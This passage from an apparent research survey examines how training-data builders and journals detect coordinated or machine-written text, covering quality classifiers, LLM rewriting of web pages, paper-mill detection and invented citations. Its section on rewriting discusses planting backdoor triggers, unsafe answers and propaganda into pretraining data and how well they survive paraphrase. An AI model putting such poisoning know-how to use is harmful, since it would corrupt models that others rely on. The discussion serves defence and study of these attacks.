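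Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, removed much of that uncertainty by scoring the same pages before and after rewriting. They had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. All three classifiers they tested gave the rewritten versions higher scores on average. FineWeb-Edu's average rose least, from 1.19 to 1.49. The averages for the other two classifiers, both from Nvidia, rose from just under 1.2 to about 1.6.

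At the usual cut-off of 3, about 5% to 7% of the pages went from rejection to acceptance. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas. The experiment included no human rewrites in the same style, so it can't show that the classifiers give higher scores to machine writing as such. They give higher scores to a style that a language model can easily produce, which has much the same practical effect for a dataset builder.

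Part of the bias may come from the ratings used to train the classifiers. FineWeb-Edu's classifier learned to predict a language model's ratings. When Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked people to rate 100 pages by the same criteria, the human scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a language model's. They had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

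Researchers disagree about whether language models favour each other's writing when they act as judges. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that models preferred machine-written summaries to human ones, especially when the two had little wording in common. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) compared original documents with versions that a model had rewritten, and found no strong preference for either when models judged them for search engines. Neither paper tested ratings of educational value.

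Real datasets give no sign that quality scores keep machine-written text out. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, ran a detector over pages from different years. In FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC, another large web dataset, the estimated probability of machine writing stayed flat until ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and then rose sharply. FineWeb's average educational score barely changed over the years. That steady average is weaker evidence if the pages had already passed a cut-off on the same score. Still, a dataset builder who watched only the quality score would have had no warning of the rise. AI text was also spreading fast on the web itself. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text by August 2026.

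### Rewriting pages before training

Many developers now use language models to rewrite web pages before training on them, as DatologyAI did for Trinity Large. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) describe this as standard practice and cite two trillion tokens of rewritten text made for Nemotron-CC. They built their own 486-billion-token dataset, FinePhrase, by rewriting FineWeb pages as maths problems, lists of questions and answers, tables and tutorials.

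Rewriting a page with a model could unintentionally filter it, since the model may drop text that doesn't belong there. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed every filter. They planted several kinds of text, using more than 250 pages for each, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the pages one paragraph at a time.

| What was planted | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Random characters as the answer to a question with a trigger | 1.2% |
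| The question repeated word for word | 1.0% |
| A trigger attached to an unsafe answer | 6.7% |
| The unsafe answer itself | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting destroyed crude strings and kept about two thirds of the claims. It would therefore be a decent defence against the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, which depend on an exact trigger followed by gibberish. It is a poor defence against propaganda, because a faithful paraphrase is supposed to keep the page's claims. However, the test covered only one rewriting model and one prompt. A page rewritten as a maths problem may well lose more of its claims than one rewritten in smoother prose.

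Rewriting may even make a coordinated corpus more effective. If many planted pages share wording, the rewriter varies it, and Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents implant beliefs more deeply in a model than paraphrases of a single description do. FinePhrase uses four formats, so one planted page could become several different-looking documents.

Builders also have a reason to rewrite pages that they would once have thrown away. Niklaus and colleagues trained one model on good web text alone and another on an equal mixture of good text and rewritten low-quality pages. The second model scored higher on their tests, 12.99 against 11.82. A planted page with a poor quality score could therefore enter the training data in rewritten form.

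Style-based detection becomes much harder after rewriting, because the wording then comes largely from the rewriter. Detectors also differ in how they classify rewritten human text. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that identifies websites consisting mostly of machine-written text. When language models rewrote the text of 328 human-written sites, the method flagged no more than three of them. *DeBERTa-Sentinel* (2026), another detector, was trained on data that labelled model paraphrases of human text as machine-written, so it would tend to flag every page in a rewritten dataset, whether planted or honest. The *DeGenTWeb* method would mostly leave rewritten human pages unflagged, but the 328 sites included no machine-written pages that a second model had rewritten, so this test doesn't show whether the method would catch them.

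Searches for template reuse have a similar problem, because the models that rewrite web text also reuse templates. Niklaus and colleagues examined 10,000 maths problems that one model, Qwen 3, had produced from web pages, and 7,619 of them had the same opening. A search of that text for a campaign's templates would find Qwen's first.

Some traces of the source survive rewriting. Mansour and Heckel had GPT-4o-mini rewrite passages from C4 and FineWeb and trained a classifier to tell which dataset each had come from. The classifier was 87.4% accurate on the original text and 83.2%, 79.5% or 66.0% accurate on the rewritten text, depending on how much freedom the prompt gave the model. Guessing would score 50%. But the classifier was trained on 160 million tokens of labelled text from each dataset, and no one has such data for a campaign they haven't found yet. Dataset builders looking for coordinated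 text would do better to examine the original pages before any rewriting, and to record which page each rewritten document came from.

### What dataset makers disclose about screening

Published dataset descriptions often detail what the makers remove. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) gives exact rules for length, repetition, obscene words and language. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on an Italian model, says that e-mail and public IP addresses are anonymised in the FineWeb data it uses. These rules serve privacy and readability, but none of them would pick out a well-written page that belongs to a campaign.

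Builders sometimes search their data for specific text. *FLUX* (2026) compared about 62 million documents with the questions in standard AI tests, because a model that has seen the questions gets inflated scores. It found 243 overlapping documents and excluded them. Builders could search for known propaganda in the same way, much as Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX for state media. But this method needs a copy of the text to search for, so it can't find a campaign that nobody has identified.

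A few developers check where pages come from, as TildeOpen's did when they removed the Pravda network. For one later collection of scientific and educational pages, *Olmo 3*'s developers started their crawler from hand-made lists of valuable sites and kept only the top 2.83% of what it gathered. An unknown propaganda site would struggle to get into such a collection, but so would most honest small sites.

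*Fanar* (2025) describes an Arabic model whose developers had people judge the most common sites in its web data by reading samples of their articles. It also reports that adverts and pages written to rank well in search engines passed the first two rounds of filtering. Such commercial spam is the closest thing to coordinated text that most model builders deal with. The developers responded by adding more filters, including a classifier for educational value that was right about 70% of the time.

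Niklaus and colleagues state that they don't filter for or against any topic, and that FinePhrase keeps FineWeb's distribution of content. That is a reasonable policy for a general dataset, since filtering by topic would soon require taking sides. It also means that if a campaign has flooded an obscure subject in FineWeb, that subject will probably be flooded in FinePhrase too.

All of this evidence comes from developers who publish their methods. Zhang and colleagues note that companies running commercial crawlers, including AI companies, do not disclose what the crawlers fetch or store. Some AI companies may already screen for coordinated text, but outsiders cannot check.

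## The paper-mill record: wording and templates

Journals can miss coordinated text for much the same reason as training pipelines. *AI for detecting paper mill papers* (2026), an editorial in the medical journal The BMJ, points out that mill papers appear in many journals and that people usually examine them one at a time. A single invented study of a gene and a cancer may look unremarkable, but wording that recurs across papers by unconnected authors is easier to recognise. Investigators have spent years collecting such wording.

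### Tortured phrases

A *tortured phrase* is an established scientific term in which software has replaced the usual words with odd synonyms. "Artificial intelligence" becomes "counterfeit consciousness", "immune system" becomes "invulnerable framework", and "signal to noise" becomes "flag to clamor". Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov first described the pattern in *Tortured phrases* (2021). They suspected that advanced language models were the cause but had no definitive proof.

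The simpler explanation, now the usual one, is that mills copy passages from existing papers and run them through a paraphrasing tool to get past plagiarism checkers, which look for matching strings of words (Besançon, 2025, *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"*). The tool replaces words with synonyms even inside technical terms, so "random forest", the name of a statistical method, may become "arbitrary timberland".

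A tortured phrase is evidence that someone disguised copied text, which is more than most stylistic signals can show. Poor English is an unlikely cause because, as Besançon argues, researchers who write clumsy sentences in a second language still know the standard terms of their field.

Cabanac and colleagues built the Problematic Paper Screener, a program that searches the scientific literature for a list of known tortured phrases. It flags papers that contain several, and a person then has to check each one because articles about tortured phrases also contain them. Besançon expected the program to flag his own essay and a person to clear it.

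One scan of papers from IEEE, a large publisher of engineering and computing research, found 47,581 with problems of any kind, including 6,583 with tortured phrases. Besançon reported a few hundred of the 6,583 on PubPeer, where readers comment on published papers, but most of those he reported remain published.

The Screener can't find a phrase that nobody has added to its list. Maiti, Panth and Satapathy (2025), in *Semantic Reconstruction of Adversarial Plagiarism*, argue that this makes it effective for known phrases but brittle against new ones. Language models cause a bigger problem, because they seldom produce tortured phrases unless someone asks for them. A model chooses words that suit the context, so in a statistics paper it writes "random forest". A mill that switches from a paraphrasing tool to a language model therefore stops leaving this trace, even if it isn't trying to avoid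 detection.

Maiti and colleagues replaced the list with a measure of how improbable a phrase is. They used SciBERT, a small language model trained on about 1.14 million scientific papers. The program hides each token of a phrase in turn and asks SciBERT how likely that token is, given the words around it. The phrase's score is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities:

score = (1 ÷ number of tokens) × sum of log P(token given its context)

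A score below −8 counts as an anomaly. With natural logarithms, that corresponds to a typical probability of about one in 3,000 per token. The program then searches a collection of genuine papers for the likely source and tries to recover the original term. It recovered the term in 23.67% of 300 test sentences, even though the test supplied the correct source document each time. A version without access to the source recovered none.

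This method can catch tortured phrases that aren't on any list, but it still depends on the wording being improbable. Language models are trained to produce probable wording, so their paraphrases are likely to go undetected.

### Traces that language models leave

Some authors paste in a chatbot's output without reading it. Besançon lists published papers that contain "regenerate response", a button label from ChatGPT, or "as of my last knowledge update in". These phrases are nearly conclusive evidence of chatbot use, but an author can find and remove them in one careful reading.

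Changes in vocabulary are harder to avoid and much harder to interpret. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compares word frequencies in scientific papers from two periods. "Underscore" became about 21 times as common, "enhance" about three times and "utilize" about twice. "Prompt" became nine times as common, presumably because many researchers now write about prompting language models. The paper also examines text that a model had modified, in which "enhance" and "utilize" became six to seven times as common.

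Counts like these can show that writing across a whole journal has changed. They are little help in judging a single paper, because honest authors also use language models to improve their English, and researchers who write in a second language have the most to gain. General detectors of machine-written text have the same problem.

Invented references are easier to check, since a program can look up whether the cited work exists. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites counts of nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, and 53 such papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Most of the researchers who wrote those papers were probably careless and not clients of a mill.

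Invented people are a more recent sign. *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) describes a preprint from Samsung and the University of Warsaw about names that language models repeatedly give to imaginary experts, such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. Certain names also tend to appear together. The researchers searched Zenodo, a repository where anyone with a free account can obtain a permanent identifier for a document, and found 1,655 records that listed such "ghost" authors, nonexistent journals and false publication dates.

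Recurring names can also be a sign of machine-written text outside science. A false rumour on Facebook about Alex Pretti, a nurse killed by US Border Patrol agents in January 2026, cited an "executive director Dr. Elena Vasquez", and a company selling supposedly human-written medical research listed an Elena Vasquez as its founder. The only connection between the rumour and the company is probably that language models often use this name. A recurring name can therefore suggest which model wrote a text, but it doesn't show that two texts belong to the same campaign. The preprint's lead author also told Maiberg that the names may soon stop identifying particular models, because text containing them is now entering other models' training data.

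### A classifier trained on retracted papers

Scancar and colleagues gave a program examples of mill papers and other papers and let it find the differences, without specifying any suspicious phrases. The mill papers came from the database of Retraction Watch, a non-profit that records retractions. The database listed 64,457 retractions in June 2025, of which 5,657 in the PubMed index of medical research carried the tag "Paper Mill". Limiting these to original cancer research with its text intact left the researchers with 2,202 papers.

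They needed an equal number of genuine papers, but nobody can certify thousands of papers as genuine. So they chose groups that seemed unlikely to include paper-mill products, and removed any paper with an unresolved complaint or other reported problem on PubPeer.

| Source of the control papers | Share |
|---|---|
| Institutions in Sweden, Finland and Norway | 33% |
| Four elite journals, from authors elsewhere | 33% |
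| Highly cited papers from Taiwan | 28% |
| The same four journals, from Chinese institutions | 5% |

The classifier is a version of BERT, a small language model that can take in only 512 tokens. The researchers split each title and abstract into sentences, gave every sentence the label of its paper, and trained BERT to predict the label. For a new paper, the classifier scores each sentence and averages the scores. Adding information about sentence order didn't improve the results. The researchers set the cut-off high to reduce false alarms.

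The first test used retracted papers that the classifier had not seen, and gave the 87% sensitivity and 96% specificity already described. The second used 3,094 suspected mill papers that experts had identified from manipulated images, with 3,100 new controls. Sensitivity was again 87%, and specificity was 99%. The researchers also ran the classifier on 873 papers that earlier studies had reported for wrongly identified or unverifiable gene sequences or cell lines. It flagged 72% of them, although it used only titles and abstracts and had no information about those errors. The 72% doesn't measure sensitivity, because not all of the 873 papers came from mills.

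They then screened 2,647,471 cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024. The classifier flagged 261,245, or 9.87%. The flagged share rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s, and varied widely between groups of papers.

| Group | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| First author in China | 36% |
| First author in Iran | 20% |
| First author in the United States | 2% |
| Stomach cancer | 22% |
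| Epidemiology and population studies | under 2% |
| The most cited tenth of journals, in 2022 | 12% |

How many of these flags are correct depends heavily on which specificity applies. Scancar and colleagues' estimate of about 0.7 for precision assumes that a tenth of the papers come from mills and uses the rates from the first test. But those assumptions imply that the classifier would flag more than 12% of papers, and it flagged 9.87%. If the test rates hold in the wider literature, the share of mill papers follows from the share of flags:

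share from mills = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The first test's rates give a share of 6.7% and a precision of 59%, while the second's give 10.4% and 92%. An increase of a little over three percentage points in specificity thus reduces the proportion of wrong flags from about two in five to one in twelve.

### What the classifier may have learned

The published response in the BMJ was favourable. Pakenham-Walsh (2026), in *BMJ: AI for detecting paper mills*, quotes the linked editorial, in which Candal-Pedreira and Ruano-Ravina call the study "a timely and necessary contribution" and conclude that large-scale detection "might be feasible". Scancar and colleagues set out the most serious objections themselves.

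The controls are unlike most cancer papers. A paper in *Cell* differs from a mill paper in many ways unrelated to fraud, including its subject, its ambition and probably how much editing it received. A classifier could do well in the tests by recognising elite science and flagging everything else. Scancar and colleagues argue that a random sample of the literature would have included undetected mill papers. They accept that their choice is open to criticism and may leave the classifier worse at recognising subtler fakes. The second test doesn't rule out that the classifier is only recognising elite science, because its controls came from the same Nordic countries and elite journals.

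The classifier may also have learned to recognise how Chinese researchers write English, because papers from Chinese institutions dominate the retracted examples. The researchers used Taiwanese papers as controls to prevent this, since their authors mostly work in a Mandarin-speaking country. These controls help, but the researchers chose the most cited Taiwanese papers, which may be better written than average.

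Scancar and colleagues reply mainly by pointing to the classifier's errors, which they take as a sign that it doesn't systematically flag Chinese papers. It wrongly flagged only 39 of 3,375 controls, and 90% of the mill papers it missed had a first author in China, compared with 47% of papers in the validation sets overall.

The comparison does little to rule out bias in the classifier. Half of the papers behind the 47% were controls, and few of those were Chinese, so roughly nine in ten of the mill papers must have been Chinese. The missed papers were therefore about as likely to be Chinese as the mill papers in general, as we would expect whether or not the classifier was biased. The low number of false alarms is also weak evidence about ordinary Chinese papers, because the controls contained hardly any.

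The classifier flagged only about 1% of papers from the early 2000s, before anyone had reported a paper mill, and 2% of American papers. Its false-positive rate in those groups can't be higher than that, which supports the second test's specificity over the first's. No similar result limits the rate for recent Chinese papers, which make up about two thirds of all the flags. A fair test would need several hundred ordinary Chinese papers that experts had checked in detail, and Scancar and colleagues suggest that future research do something similar.

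Subject matter could also mislead the classifier. The training examples included many papers about microRNAs, small molecules that regulate genes, and a legitimate paper about them may use many of the same words. Scancar and colleagues can't say which features BERT uses. They also acknowledge that the classifier might flag a legitimate paper because a mill had copied it.

*Detecting Fraud-Associated Characteristics in the Medical AI Literature*, a preprint, describes a similar classifier that combined seven kinds of signal, including tortured phrases, formulaic structure and odd citations, in 2,478 papers on medical AI. It separated retracted papers from the rest fairly well, but its most important features were variety of vocabulary and number of references, which are signs of general writing quality rather than fraud. The preprint attributes this to the mass retractions at Hindawi in 2021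 and 2022, which dominated its examples. Different kinds of fraud also left different traces. For instance, papers retracted for AI-generated content had twice as much stock wording as the others.

These doubts matter less if a flag only leads to a closer look. Three journals from one large publisher are testing Scancar and colleagues' classifier on cancer manuscripts. Editors make every decision and never reject a paper because of the classifier alone. Editors don't tell authors about flags, and the researchers have kept the code and trained model private, so that mills can't use this information to adjust their templates. This secrecy also prevents outsiders from testing the classifier for bias.

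### Why the flags stopped rising

The number of flagged papers grew exponentially until 2022, then fell slightly in 2023 and 2024. Scancar and colleagues suggest the decline may have occurred because publishers began to stop mill papers, mills adopted new templates after generative AI became available, or PubMed had not yet listed all the latest papers.

Each is plausible. Wiley's closure of 19 journals, for example, removed places for mills to publish. Slow listing would lower the number of papers flagged, but not the share, unless PubMed listed mill papers later than others. The training examples may also contribute. Retractions take time, so few papers from 2023 and 2024 were available, and the classifier probably recognizes older templates best.

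There is independent evidence that the mass production of papers has changed. *Meeting the challenges posed by mass-produced manuscripts and click-data science* (Richardson and Spick, 2025) describes a flood of low-quality papers that use generative AI and large public health datasets, such as the UK Biobank and a long-running American health survey. An author can search these datasets for a link between almost any two things and have software write up the result. Such papers look more like epidemiology than laboratory research on genes. Scancar and colleagues' classifier flagged under 2% of epidemiology papers, and epidemiology was slightly over-represented among the mill papers it missed. A shift towards this kind of paper would therefore look like a decline in fraud in the classifier's results.

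The existing results can't distinguish between these explanations. Retraining the classifier on recently confirmed mill papers and rescreening papers from 2023 and 2024 would help. If the retrained classifier flagged many more papers, new templates would be the likely cause. QUT (2026), the Australian university where part of the team works, reports that the researchers plan to improve the classifier as more cases are confirmed.

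### What a wording classifier needs

Scancar and colleagues' method depends on confirmed cases, which existed only because publishers had investigated papers and given reasons for retracting them. Even these labels are uncertain, because Retraction Watch staff assigned the "Paper Mill" tag by interpreting notices that publishers had written to different standards. For a new propaganda campaign, the first confirmed cases would have to come from another method.

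The classifier also needs documents of one kind. The researchers excluded review articles and clinical trials because they expected mills to use different templates for each, and they trained only on cancer research. A web campaign can include news stories, product reviews and forum answers. An investigator would probably need a separate classifier for each, trained on its own examples.

Finally, the template has to stay in use long enough for someone to find it, confirm it and train a detector on it. Mills reused theirs for years, perhaps because journals rarely caught them. A language model can produce a new template with little effort. It may introduce regularities, as the repeated names suggest, but these come from the model, so they also appear in honest text it produces.

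A classifier like this could still be useful after investigators have exposed a campaign. A dataset builder could use a few thousand of the campaign's pages as examples to search for others in the same style that the investigators missed. Most of the flags would be wrong because such pages are expected to be rare on the web, but a builder might accept that if the search covered only one subject or one set of websites.

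### A nonsense term that reached the models

"Vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless phrase that sounds like a laboratory technique, has spread from the scientific literature to the output of commercial language models. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that a Russian chemist, writing under a pseudonym, pointed it out on PubPeer in November 2022. Magazinov, one of the researchers who described tortured phrases, searched for it and found several papers, most with authors from Iran. He suggested that it came from a bad scan of a 1959 article, where "vegetative" and "electron microscopy" appeared side by side in adjacent columns.

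Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced "vegetative electron microscopy" to two separate errors. Scans of two papers from the 1950s had joined words across columns. The term then appeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, apparently as a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a real and very common technique. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

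According to Retraction Watch's *Seven years after ‘noncompliance’ finding, whistleblowers push for retractions* (2025), Magazinov also suggested that a language model may have learned the phrase from the 1959 scan and repeated it in generated text, which a network of Iranian fraudsters then plagiarised. This could explain some later papers, but it fits the earliest ones poorly because the 2017 paper is older than any model known to produce the phrase.

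Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the term by giving them snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-2 and BERT did not produce it, but GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently did, as did later models including GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and inferred that the term most likely reached the models through Common Crawl. They couldn't inspect the commercial models' full training data to confirm this.

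The case is good evidence that, without anyone planning it, a meaningless term can pass from scientific papers into training data, survive filtering and persist in models from two companies. Google Scholar listed only 22 papers containing the term by April 2025, but nobody knows how many copies of those papers, or of the old scans, the crawlers had collected.

It is weaker evidence about what models treat as true. The test gave each model the words that come just before the term in a real document, so it measured recall, much like DFRLab's test with RT articles. It didn't ask the models to explain the technique or recommend it for an experiment. The term also had an unusual advantage over a false political claim, because hardly any text contradicted it.

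The Problematic Paper Screener now flags the term as a possible sign of AI-generated text, but it could do so only after the chemist noticed it, more than two years after GPT-3's release. It would be easy to filter every page containing the term out of future training data, but as Snoswell and colleagues note, this would also remove articles that explain the mistake, including their own.

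## The paper-mill record: citations, images and people

A paper mill that rewrites its templates still needs figures, references, author names and an editor's approval for each paper. Investigators can therefore ignore the wording and look for editors, images and citations that papers have in common. Richardson, Hong and colleagues used several of these connections in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (PNAS, 2025).

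### Editors who accept too many retracted papers

PLOS ONE, a large open-access journal, names the editor who handled each article. Richardson and colleagues downloaded the records of 276,956 articles, of which the journal had retracted 702. For each of 18,329 editors, they counted how many of the articles the editor accepted had been retracted.

The researchers gave each article a probability of retraction based on the journal's rate for that year, because a raw count of retractions would be unfair to editors who handled many articles or served in years with many retractions. Adding up these probabilities for one editor's articles gives the number of retractions expected by chance. The Poisson binomial distribution, which allows each article a different probability, then gives the probability of a count at least as high as the editor's actual one.

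Suppose an editor accepted 100 articles in years when the journal retracted one article in 400, which is about its overall average. The editor would have 0.25 expected retractions and about a 1 in 500 chance of three or more. If all 18,329 editors had similar workloads, almost 40 of them would reach three by luck, so three retractions would be weak evidence against any one editor. Five or more would be much stronger evidence, with a chance of about 1 in 170,000. To account for the number of editors tested, Richardson and colleagues used a correction that aims to keep false flags to about 5% of all flags.

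The test flagged 22 editors for retractions and 33 for articles that had drawn comments on PubPeer. The researchers also looked for people whose submissions went to flagged editors unusually often. In all, they identified 45 suspect editors, who made up 0.25% of PLOS ONE's editors but had handled 1.3% of its articles and 30.2% of its retracted ones. Twenty-five of them had also written articles that the journal retracted. The members of one group, who were in four countries, had sent most of their submissions to one another.

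The 30.2% is less surprising because the researchers picked most of these editors for having many retracted or criticised articles. The test also treats retractions as independent events, which they often aren't. PLOS's head of publication ethics told Retraction Watch, in *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like 'emptying an overflowing bathtub'* (2025), that the publisher had noticed more mill activity four or five years earlier and had been investigating networks since. If PLOS found a few bad papers and then checked everything else the same editor had handled, the test results partly reflect that investigation. The editors' habit of handling each other's papers is better evidence of collusion, because a high retraction count doesn't by itself produce that pattern.

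An honest editor in a field that mills favour would also accumulate retractions. Richardson and colleagues had enough data to check this only for cell biology, where their conclusions held. A flag on an editor is also weak evidence about any one article. The published figures imply that PLOS ONE had retracted about 6% of the articles these 45 people accepted, compared with 0.2% of those accepted by everyone else.

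Fast acceptance was a weaker signal. The test flagged 88 editors for accepting articles within 30 days unusually often, but few authors seemed to seek them out. PLOS ONE had once encouraged editors to decide quickly, so the test may have flagged honest editors too.

IEEE doesn't make its conference editors' names available in a usable form, so the researchers treated each conference as a single editor. They flagged 183 conferences for having too many papers with tortured phrases. In at least seven conference series that had run for three years or more, they flagged every year's conference. IEEE told Retraction Watch that it believes its measures identify almost all submissions that fall short of its standards.

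### Papers joined by the same image

If two papers about different experiments contain the same picture of cells, at least one of them misdescribes its experiment. Richardson and colleagues collected PubPeer reports of such duplicates and linked any two papers that shared an image. They kept only networks of at least 30 papers, which left 2,213 papers in 20 separate networks, the largest with 622.

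Software then divided the networks into clusters of closely linked papers. In nearly every cluster, the papers had appeared at around the same time and with the same few publishers, far more often than expected by chance. This fits a business that produces papers in batches from a stock of images and can reliably get them into certain journals. ISMPP (2026), a society for medical publication professionals, likewise describes banks of images that sellers create, market and replace once the images are used up.

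The method is powerful because it can lead an investigator from one suspect paper to others that have nothing in common with it. If paper A shares an image with B, and B shares another with C, an investigator who starts from A can reach C through B. Someone has to notice the duplicates, but the method needs no classifier or examples of confirmed fraud.

Volunteers usually find the duplicate images, and this may exaggerate the clustering, because a person who finds one duplicate will probably look next at papers from the same journal and year. A mill that makes a new image for every paper leaves no duplicates to link its papers. Even documented links often don't lead to retractions. Publishers had retracted only 34.1% of the papers in the networks.

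### A broker that changes journals

The Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA) is an Indian business that sells theses, conference places and journal publication. Its website lists journals in which it guarantees to place a client's article. Richardson and colleagues used archived copies of the site to track the list, which grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. In total, 188 different journals appeared on it at some point.

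Clients usually want a journal that appears in Scopus or Web of Science, the large indexes that many universities use to decide which publications count. The indexes can remove a journal for poor editorial practice. Scopus later removed 13, or a third, of the 39 Scopus journals that ARDA listed in 2020. It removed 0.5% of all the journals it covered that year. ARDA dropped one group of removed journals from its site in May 2021 and then added others.

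A broker's advertisement doesn't prove that a journal is complicit, but the contents of some of these journals are hard to explain otherwise. A journal about HIV/AIDS care published a paper on roasting hazelnuts. In the five journals whose archives the researchers checked, between 34% and 98.7% of articles fell outside the journal's stated subject.

ARDA shows how quickly a blocklist of sources can go out of date. When indexes removed journals it used, ARDA had to find new ones, but it found them faster than the indexes could react.

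### How fast the problem is growing

Richardson and colleagues also combined experts' lists of suspected mill papers into a collection of 32,786. The number published each year had been doubling every 1.5 years, compared with every 3.3 years for retracted papers and every 15 years for all papers. At those rates, the annual number of suspected mill papers grows tenfold in five years, while the annual number of all papers grows by about a quarter.

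But these are only the papers that someone has caught, so part of the growth may come from more people looking. Scancar and colleagues' classifier avoids this problem by applying the same test to every year. It also showed exponential growth until 2022, followed by a slight fall, so the two sources agree about the 2010s but may not agree about the current trend.

A comparison between fields is more reliable. In six areas of RNA biology, journals published corrections for 1.5% to 2.5% of papers, which suggests that readers check all six about equally. Retraction rates ranged widely, from about 0.1% for the gene-editing tool CRISPR to a peak of about 4% for microRNAs in cancer. *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise* (Richardson, 2025) suggests that mills prefer fields where they can produce plausible papers by putting new elements into a fixed template.

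### Odd and overlapping reference lists

References connect papers too. Mills cite their own papers and may also add irrelevant references to raise a client's citation count. *Paper Mill Subtypes in Medical AI*, the supplement to the study of seven signals introduced earlier, lists the reasons journals gave for 2,872 retractions. Concerns about referencing or attribution appear in 74.7% of those retractions, but this broad category covers honest mistakes as well as sold citations.

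A program can search for groups of papers that cite each other far more than outsiders cite them, or for references whose subject is far from the paper's own. Both searches produce false alarms. A small research community cites itself heavily because nobody else works on its subject, and good papers sometimes borrow ideas from distant fields.

Unusually similar reference lists are another possible sign of a common source. The usual measure is the *Jaccard index*, which divides the number of works that appear in both lists by the number of different works in the two lists combined. If two surveys cite 100 works each and have 65 in common, they cite 135 different works between them:

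65 ÷ (100 + 100 − 65) = 65 ÷ 135 ≈ 0.48

With 40 works in common, the index would be 40 ÷ 160, or 0.25. The index also depends on the lengths of the lists. If one list has 50 works and the other 200, and 40 appear in both, the shorter list shares 80% of its references but the index is only 0.19.

In *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) compared the references of ten recent surveys on one machine-learning topic. Two of these surveys shared 60% to 70% of their references on average. Surveys on similar topics from before 2022 shared less than 40%, and two surveys picked without regard to topic shared less than 1%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the recent surveys may have a common AI source, but add that the overlap is not definitive proof.

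There are good innocent explanations. The surveys covered the same topic, and any competent survey has to cite the field's best-known papers. Their authors probably used the same search engines and read each other's work. If the topic was new, there may have been little else to cite. The figure for unrelated surveys is therefore the wrong comparison. The figure for earlier surveys is only somewhat better, because it comes from a small sample on different topics.

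Honest use of AI could also make reference lists converge. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined papers containing at least one reference that a language model had probably fabricated. Even among their genuine references, these papers tended to cite more productive and more cited authors than similar papers did. If models keep recommending the same prominent work, researchers who separately ask for help with the same topic will end up with similar lists.

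Citation overlap would be better evidence if famous works counted for less. It means almost nothing when two surveys of language models both cite the paper that introduced the standard architecture, but if they share six obscure papers on soil chemistry, the overlap should be investigated.

### References to works that do not exist

Several teams have now checked on a large scale whether cited works exist, which sounds easier than judging whether a citation is appropriate. The largest audit to confirm individual cases appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that a team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of them.

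Rates in computer science are higher. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) made the count of three language-processing conferences mentioned earlier, and half of the affected papers came from the latest one. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gives that audit's yearly rates. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that the 53 affected papers from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS were among 4,841 the company GPTZero scanned. Each of the 53 had passed three to five reviewers.

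| Papers with at least one invented reference | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 1 in 2,828 | – | 1 in 458 | 1 in 277 |
| Three language-processing conferences | – | 1 in 357 | 1 in 39 | – |
| NeurIPS | – | – | 1 in 91 | – |

Zhao and colleagues estimate a much larger total: 146,932 invented references in 2025 across four collections of papers. They estimate that 8,140 of these appeared in August alone in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. That is twice as many as Topaz's team confirmed in the same archive over about three years.

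Differences in method explain much of the gap. Topaz's team checked only references with a standard identifier, about 97 million of the 125.6 million they collected, and confirmed individual cases. Zhao and colleagues counted titles that they couldn't find in any database, then subtracted the rate at which this happened before language models were common. Their method can't identify which references are fake, and it depends on ordinary errors staying at their earlier rate. But it can detect fakes that have no identifier, and references invented by a language model may well lack one.

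Errors by reference-checking programs can easily outnumber the invented references they find. An early version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of references in 50 surveys of language models were invented. After a check against the surveys' source files, the rate fell to about 0.14%. Faulty extraction and classification had produced the rest. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) began with 464 suspicious references and could confirm only 30 as invented after checking by hand.

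Even a confirmed fake reference is weak evidence of a paper mill. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references are spread thinly over many papers, and that papers whose references are mostly unmatched remain rare. Authors who accept a chatbot's suggestions without looking them up would produce this pattern. In an interview by 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz says that he began the audit after a journal editor queried a fake reference that an AI tool had added to his own commentary, and that he had missed it despite checking.

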